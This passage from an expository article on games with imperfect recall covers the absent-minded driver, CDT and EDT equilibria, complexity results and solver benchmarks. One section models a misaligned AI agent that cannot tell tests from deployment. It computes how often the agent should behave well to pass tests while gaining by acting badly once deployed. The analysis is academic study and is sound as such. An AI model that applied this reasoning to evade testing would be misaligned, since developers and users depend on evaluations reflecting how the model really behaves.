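p₁p₂q + (1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2)(1 − q).

The payoff no longer contains a square and is linear in each agent's own probability, so the usual existence proof works again. No agent moves twice, so the new game has perfect recall. The agents are also interchangeable, and Nash showed that symmetric games have symmetric equilibria. Lambert and colleagues extend his argument to find an equilibrium in which both agents use the same probability, which gives the driver a single rule to follow at both exits.

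The theorem covers even the strictest of the four versions they define, which requires the equilibrium to be a limit of equilibria in games where players make occasional mistakes. This requirement doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which the policeman always catches her, because she still has a reason to exit if he strays from the first exit more than twice as often as she continues by mistake.

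### One deviation or the same deviation everywhere

Lambert and colleagues assume that a player who deviates does so only once. Tewolde and colleagues compare this with the assumption that she deviates at every visit to the information set. They call the solutions under these two assumptions CDT and EDT equilibria, after causal and evidential decision theory. Under CDT, the driver holds her actions at other exits fixed, because her action at this exit doesn't cause them to change. Under EDT, her action is evidence of what she does whenever she is in the same position, so she assumes that she deviated at any earlier exits and will deviate at any later ones.

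The driver in the paradox assumes that her later choice will change along with her present one, but that her earlier choice will stay the same. This assumption fits neither theory. If she followed either one consistently, she would have no reason to abandon ⅔.

Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, because a player who can't gain by changing her whole strategy can't gain by changing it at one information set. Every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium. If no change at an information set raises her payoff, no small change does, and the CDT condition concerns only small changes, because it uses the slope of the payoff at the current strategy.

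The reverse implications fail. If the shooter and the goalkeeper both toss a fair coin at every move, they are in an EDT equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the shooter can gain only by changing both her choices together. Tewolde and colleagues use a longer road with three identical exits to show that a CDT equilibrium need not be an EDT equilibrium. The driver earns 6 if she leaves at the third exit and 0 otherwise. Always exiting is a CDT equilibrium, because if she continues once, she will leave at the next exit and still earn 0. It isn't an EDT equilibrium, because tossing a fair coin at every exit would earn her 0.75 on average.

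CDT and EDT equilibria differ only when a player is absentminded. Wichardt's game has no absentminded player, so it has equilibria of both kinds. The game between the driver and the policeman has CDT equilibria but no EDT equilibria. Each player has a single information set, so changing behaviour throughout it means changing the whole strategy. EDT equilibria are therefore the same as Nash equilibria in this game, and it has no Nash equilibrium.

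In an absentminded version of the penalty shoot-out, Tewolde and colleagues put the shooter's two choices into one information set, so that she no longer knows which one she is making. They also change her payoff from −1 to λ when she goes left twice and the keeper jumps left. This game has an EDT equilibrium exactly when λ is at least 3.

If λ = 3, she gets 3 on the left whichever way the keeper jumps, so he gains nothing by covering it. She can always go left while he always jumps right, and neither has a reason to change. If λ is larger, he strictly prefers to jump right. If λ is below 3, he wants to cover the left whenever she always goes there. She then prefers the right, he wants to follow her, and she prefers the left again. Randomising doesn't help her, because wherever the slope of her payoff is zero at a probability between 0 and 1, she would do better by always going right. For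 λ below 3, the game therefore has CDT equilibria but no EDT equilibrium.

### Whether the weaker concept is good enough

Lambert and colleagues argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong standard for forgetful players, because it lets them revise actions they can't control when they decide. If a deviation can change only one action, theorists can make a prediction for every finite game. The resulting equilibrium concepts agree with the standard ones in games with perfect recall, and they suit Isbell's reading of the player as an organisation whose agents can't coordinate.

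The drawback is that some of the predicted outcomes are very poor. Tewolde and colleagues describe a lone player who chooses left or right twice and forgets her first choice. She earns 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times, and 0 for a mismatch. Choosing left twice is a multiselves equilibrium, since changing either choice alone produces a mismatch. This holds however large the payoff for choosing right twice, so a multiselves equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

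Lambert and colleagues concede that their concepts may be less relevant when a player has more control over her future actions. They also don't know whether their existence theorem holds if players form beliefs other than by long-run frequency. A player who can commit in advance, as Halpern and Pass assume, would never settle for going left twice in the matching game. Despite their doubts about the paradox, Piccione and Rubinstein also think a player should commit to the best advance plan.

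The driver doesn't need a good memory to make such a commitment. She could write "always exit" on the dashboard before leaving the bar. She would then escape more often than in the multiselves equilibrium if the policeman waits at the first exit 45% of the time. That equilibrium is a reasonable prediction only if she can't choose a rule in advance, or if a different person decides at each exit and the two can't confer. If she can choose her rule before she sets off, the right test is Nash equilibrium, and her game with the policeman has none.

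## AI agents that forget or run as copies

In 2024, Tewolde and colleagues argued that perfect recall is a less safe assumption for software than for people, even though a program can keep a full record of everything it has seen and done. Designers often have reasons to make a program forget, or to build it so that it acts as a forgetful player would. A program's forgetting also follows known rules, so it is easier to represent in a game tree than human lapses of memory.

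### Four reasons to model software as forgetful

The oldest reason to build AI agents that forget is that some games, such as poker, are too big to solve directly, so programmers solve a smaller model of the game. As Gimbert and colleagues point out, a model with perfect recall has to keep every earlier distinction in all later rounds, even when it no longer matters. A program that forgets how strong its hand looked two cards ago can use the saved space to distinguish more kinds of current hand. Models of this sort were a key component of the first programs to play no-limit Texas hold'em at a superhuman level.

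Privacy is another reason for an AI agent to forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system that looks for blood donors. People will be reluctant to show it their health records unless it deletes the data of everyone it finds unsuitable. It then doesn't know whom it has already turned down.

A third reason is that some teams, such as Alice and Bob, have limited communication. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions colluding poker players. Neither colluder sees the other's cards, so if we treat the pair as one player, that player knows the first colluder's cards when he bets and has forgotten them when his partner bets.

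Finally, one program may run several times without any run having a record of what the others did. For example, a developer might test an agent in a simulation and later deploy the same agent in the real world.

### One agent in a test and in deployment

The 2026 paper turns this last case into a decision problem. A tester runs the agent in simulation and deploys it only if it behaves as intended. The agent can act well or badly by the tester's standards. If it acts badly in a test, the game ends and it gets 0. In deployment, a misaligned agent gets 10 for acting badly and 1 for acting well.

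In the smallest version, there is one test, and it always happens. The agent can't tell the test from deployment and doesn't remember the test once deployed, so both decision points are in a single information set. If it passes the test, play goes through that set twice, which is absentmindedness. The agent therefore chooses a single probability g of acting well and uses it both times.

The agent fails the test with probability 1 − g and gets 0. It passes and then acts badly with probability g(1 − g), for 10, and it acts well both times with probability g², for 1. Its expected payoff is

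10g(1 − g) + g² = 10g − 9g².

This is the absent-minded driver's problem with a payoff of 10 instead of 4 for getting home. Acting well corresponds to driving on, and acting badly to taking the exit. The agent does best by acting well with probability g = 5/9, for an expected payoff of about 2.78. It would get 1 by always acting well and 0 by always acting badly. If it had a separate information set for each occasion, it could get the full 10.

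With more tests, the agent does best to act well more often. If n tests always take place, its expected payoff is gⁿ(10 − 9g), and the best g is 10n/(9n + 9), capped at 1. For two tests this is about 0.74. With nine or more, the agent does best to act well every time, although it would still prefer the bad action in deployment.

In the example as Tewolde and colleagues present it, the number of tests is uncertain. The tester runs a first test with probability ⅘ and otherwise deploys the agent at once. After a pass, the same odds decide whether there is a second test, and there is never a third. The agent therefore faces no test with probability 1/5, one with probability 4/25 and two with probability 16/25, so its expected payoff is

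(1/5 + 4g/25 + 16g²/25)(10 − 9g).

The agent earns the most on average, about 2.43, at g ≈ 0.55. Always acting badly earns an average of 2, because one time in five there is no test, but it is still a CDT equilibrium. If the agent acted well at its first decision and badly afterwards, it would average 1.8.

### Which uses have an opponent

The tester in this model follows a fixed rule, so its choices are chance moves and the agent is the only player. Like every one-player game, this one has an equilibrium, and an equilibrium can be missing only when the agent faces an opponent.

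| Use | Opponent? | Can it lack an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model of poker | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting data on unsuitable donors | No | No |
| Team with a common goal and no rival | No | No |
| Team against another team | Yes | Yes, if members randomise separately |
| Copies under a fixed testing rule | No | No |
| Copies facing a tester who adapts | Yes | Yes |

In poker, only the simplified game that programmers solve may lack an equilibrium. The full game has one because it has perfect recall, at least for players with good memories. Programmers solve the simplified game only to get a strategy for the full game, and they judge it by how well that strategy works there.

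### How hard it is to decide whether an equilibrium exists

Several results suggest that there is no fast general procedure that determines from a game tree whether a game with an opponent has an equilibrium.

Hansen and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, even for two players with opposed interests and no chance moves. This means it is at least as difficult as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

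In 2024, Tewolde and colleagues showed that deciding whether an exact equilibrium exists is ∃R-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Real numbers matter because a forgetful player may need irrational probabilities. Hansen and colleagues give a one-player game with expected payoff −2p³ − (1 − p)³, where the best probability p is √2 − 1, which cannot be written exactly as a fraction or a finite decimal.

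The approximate problem avoids this difficulty. The task is to distinguish games that have an exact equilibrium from games that have no equilibrium even within a given small tolerance. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning that it belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ and is as hard as any problem in it. The class contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some easily checked condition holds?" Whether a game has a Nash equilibrium is a question of this form, where x is a set of strategies, y is a deviation, and the condition is that the player who deviates gains nothing. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than those in NP. The result holds even for zero-sum games without absentmindedness.

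Removing chance moves doesn't make any of this easier, because an absentminded player can simulate a fair coin. Hansen and colleagues let a player choose left or right twice in one information set and give her 0 if she makes the same choice both times. Left-right leads to one branch and right-left to another. If she chooses left with probability p, she reaches each branch with probability p(1 − p), so the two are equally likely whatever p she picks. If the branches are worth reaching, she will pick p = ½ because that maximizes her chance of reaching them.

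### A branch without an equilibrium

The proof of the 2024 results uses the penalty shoot-out as a component. Start with some other zero-sum game, here called H, for which it is hard to decide whether player 1 can guarantee herself at least 0. Then build a larger game around it:

1. Player 2 moves first. He can stop, in which case both players get 0, or continue.
2. If he continues, a fair coin sends play either to H or to the forgetful penalty shoot-out, with player 1 as the shooter.

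In any equilibrium of the larger game, player 2 must stop every time. If player 2 sometimes continued, play would sometimes reach the shoot-out, where one of the players can always gain by changing strategy. That change would also raise that player's expected payoff in the larger game, so the original strategies couldn't be an equilibrium.

Whether player 2 is willing to stop depends on H. If player 1 can guarantee herself at least 0 in H, she plays a strategy that does so, and in the shoot-out she tosses a fair coin at each choice, which guarantees her 0. Player 2 can't push her below 0 by continuing, so he may as well stop. Play then never reaches player 1's moves, so she can't gain by changing her strategy either, and in that case the larger game has an equilibrium.

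If player 1 can't guarantee 0 in H, then whatever strategy she uses there, player 2 has a reply that makes her lose on average. In the shoot-out, he can always keep her payoff at 0 or below. Continuing is therefore strictly better for him than stopping, and the larger game has no equilibrium.

So the larger game has an equilibrium exactly when player 1 can guarantee at least 0 in H. A fast test for equilibria would therefore also determine whether player 1 can do this, a problem already known to be hard. The argument gives ∃R-hardness when only one player in H matters, and the Σ₂ᵖ result when two do.

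### Why CDT equilibria are easier

Every finite game has a CDT equilibrium, so the only problem is to find one. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding an approximate one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a fixed-point argument guarantees a solution, and it includes finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game with perfect recall. No fast general method is known for these problems either, but they are believed to be much easier than Σ₂ᵖ-complete ones. Deciding whether an EDT equilibrium exists is ∃R-hard in the exact case and Σ₂ᵖ-complete in the approximate one, as the bounds for Nash equilibria suggest.

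CDT equilibria are computationally easier because they correspond to first-order optima. At a first-order optimum, a player's expected payoff has no upward slope in any direction she can move. A computer can check this one action at a time, without searching through all her other strategies.

However, a first-order optimum need not be a good plan. The agent that faces up to two tests has three first-order optima. One is the best plan, at g ≈ 0.55. Another is always acting badly (g = 0), because the payoff falls as g rises from 0. The third is at g ≈ 0.02, the bottom of a shallow dip, where the payoff curve is flat.

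### Solving single-agent problems in practice

The 2026 paper measures how well algorithms find first-order optima. Its benchmark has 61 single-agent problems of three kinds. Some are simulation problems like the one above, whose trees have up to several million decision points, outcomes and chance moves. Others are detection problems based on the privacy example. They resemble Battleship played by someone who remembers her hits but forgets her misses. The rest are random trees.

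Tewolde and colleagues compare the commercial solver Gurobi, which searches for the best plan overall, with seven methods that search only for first-order optima. Three are forms of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff, and four are forms of regret matching. At each information set, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current mixture, then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero. Neither regret matching nor RM+ requires the user to choose a step size.

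Most runs had a limit of four hours. The table gives results for five of the eight methods. Ties count towards the last column, so its figures add up to more than 100%.

| Method | Converged | Matched the best payoff found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad (adaptive gradient descent) | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

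Gurobi finished only on small problems. On a simulation problem with 34,000 nodes, it took an hour and 42 minutes to find the optimum, while RM+ reached the same payoff in under three seconds.

Regret matching clearly beats plain gradient descent, but its lead over AMSGrad is less clear. AMSGrad converged on 60 of the 61 problems and RM+ on 55, though AMSGrad had the advantage of being scored on the best of 27 settings for each problem. RM+ more often found the better plan. On one detection problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad finished in 23 minutes with a payoff of 15.87, while RM+ took more than three hours and reached 16.36.

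The simulation problems were easy for the first-order methods, which all reached the same payoff on each one. The random problems were harder. On one with about 7,000 nodes, Gurobi found a plan worth 0.53 after 25 minutes, while regret matching stopped at 0.50 in less than half a second. The paper also constructs problems in which every first-order method tested is likely to find an arbitrarily poor plan.

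None of the 61 problems has an opponent, so the benchmark gives no evidence on how these algorithms behave in a game like Wichardt's, which has no Nash equilibrium.

### Converting and certifying games

In recent work that covers games with opponents, Gimbert and colleagues prove that every game without absentmindedness can be converted into an equivalent game with A-loss recall, in which players forget only their own actions.

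Sometimes changing the order of moves is enough to reduce what a team forgets. Suppose Alice can see whether the die shows 2 before she chooses heads or tails, and Bob then chooses without seeing anything. Treated as one player, the team learns something about the die and has forgotten it by Bob's turn. But Bob's choice doesn't depend on anything that has happened, so he might as well go first. The team then forgets only what Bob chose.

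Other games need a larger tree, exponentially larger in the worst case. The conversion can help compute what a player can guarantee, but it can't create an equilibrium in a game that has none, because it preserves the expected payoffs. The shoot-out also already has A-loss recall.

*Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* gives a way to confirm that some games have an equilibrium. A game has one if each player's payoff is concave in her own strategy, meaning that a blend of two strategies never earns less than the corresponding average of their payoffs. Checking for concavity is NP-hard in general, so the paper uses a series of increasingly powerful tests instead. Each test checks whether a polynomial can be written as a sum of squares, which would prove that it is never negative. Each runs in polynomial time, and for almost all concave games one of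 them eventually succeeds. The absent-minded driver's payoff, 4p − 3p², passes easily because it curves downwards everywhere.

A game that fails the tests may still have an equilibrium. For a game with the same structure as Wichardt's, the paper computes the nearest game that passes them. Player 1's payoff in the original game includes the term 10x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities she uses at her two choices. The nearest game drops this term and changes several others by up to 10. It has an equilibrium only because she no longer needs to coordinate her two choices.

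The method also works only for fairly small games, because problems with polynomials of degree four or six are manageable only up to about a dozen variables.

### Teams that agree on a plan beforehand

Carminati and colleagues study two teams with opposed interests whose members can coordinate before play starts. The teams can therefore use mixed strategies, so an equilibrium always exists and the problem is to compute it. They prove that each such game can be converted into an equivalent two-player game with perfect recall if every player always knows how many moves have been made, a condition that rules out absentmindedness.

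The converted game may be exponentially larger, so the paper also gives a more compact way to represent each team's strategies. The size of this representation depends heavily on how much information team members have that their teammates lack. In experiments on standard test games, the method was much faster than earlier ones when there was little such information. The method doesn't help a team whose members must randomise separately. For such teams, the paper proves that computing the best guaranteed payoff is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when both sides have imperfect recall.

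### Forgetting as a commitment

In all these cases, forgetting is a constraint the player cannot avoid. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, propose that an agent could choose to forget, and benefit because others can verify that it has forgotten.

Schlegel and Sun's leading example is the sale of information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but once he has seen it he has no reason to pay. If he could send a program that inspects the information and verifiably forgets it when there is no sale, the seller could safely reveal it. A person can't prove that he has forgotten something, and an ordinary program might keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun suggest running the program on secure hardware that isolates it and lets outsiders check which code is running. They acknowledge that attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware, for instance by measuring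 how long operations take.

Schlegel and Sun model verifiable forgetting as a pill that a player can take once, in view of the other players, to merge some of her later information sets. They support the proposal with worked examples and don't report a trial with real agents. They argue that the pill makes better equilibria possible in trade and bargaining. But it also removes perfect recall, and without perfect recall, a game with more than one player is not guaranteed to have an equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Anyone who designs a market around verifiable forgetting would have to check that the game still has one.
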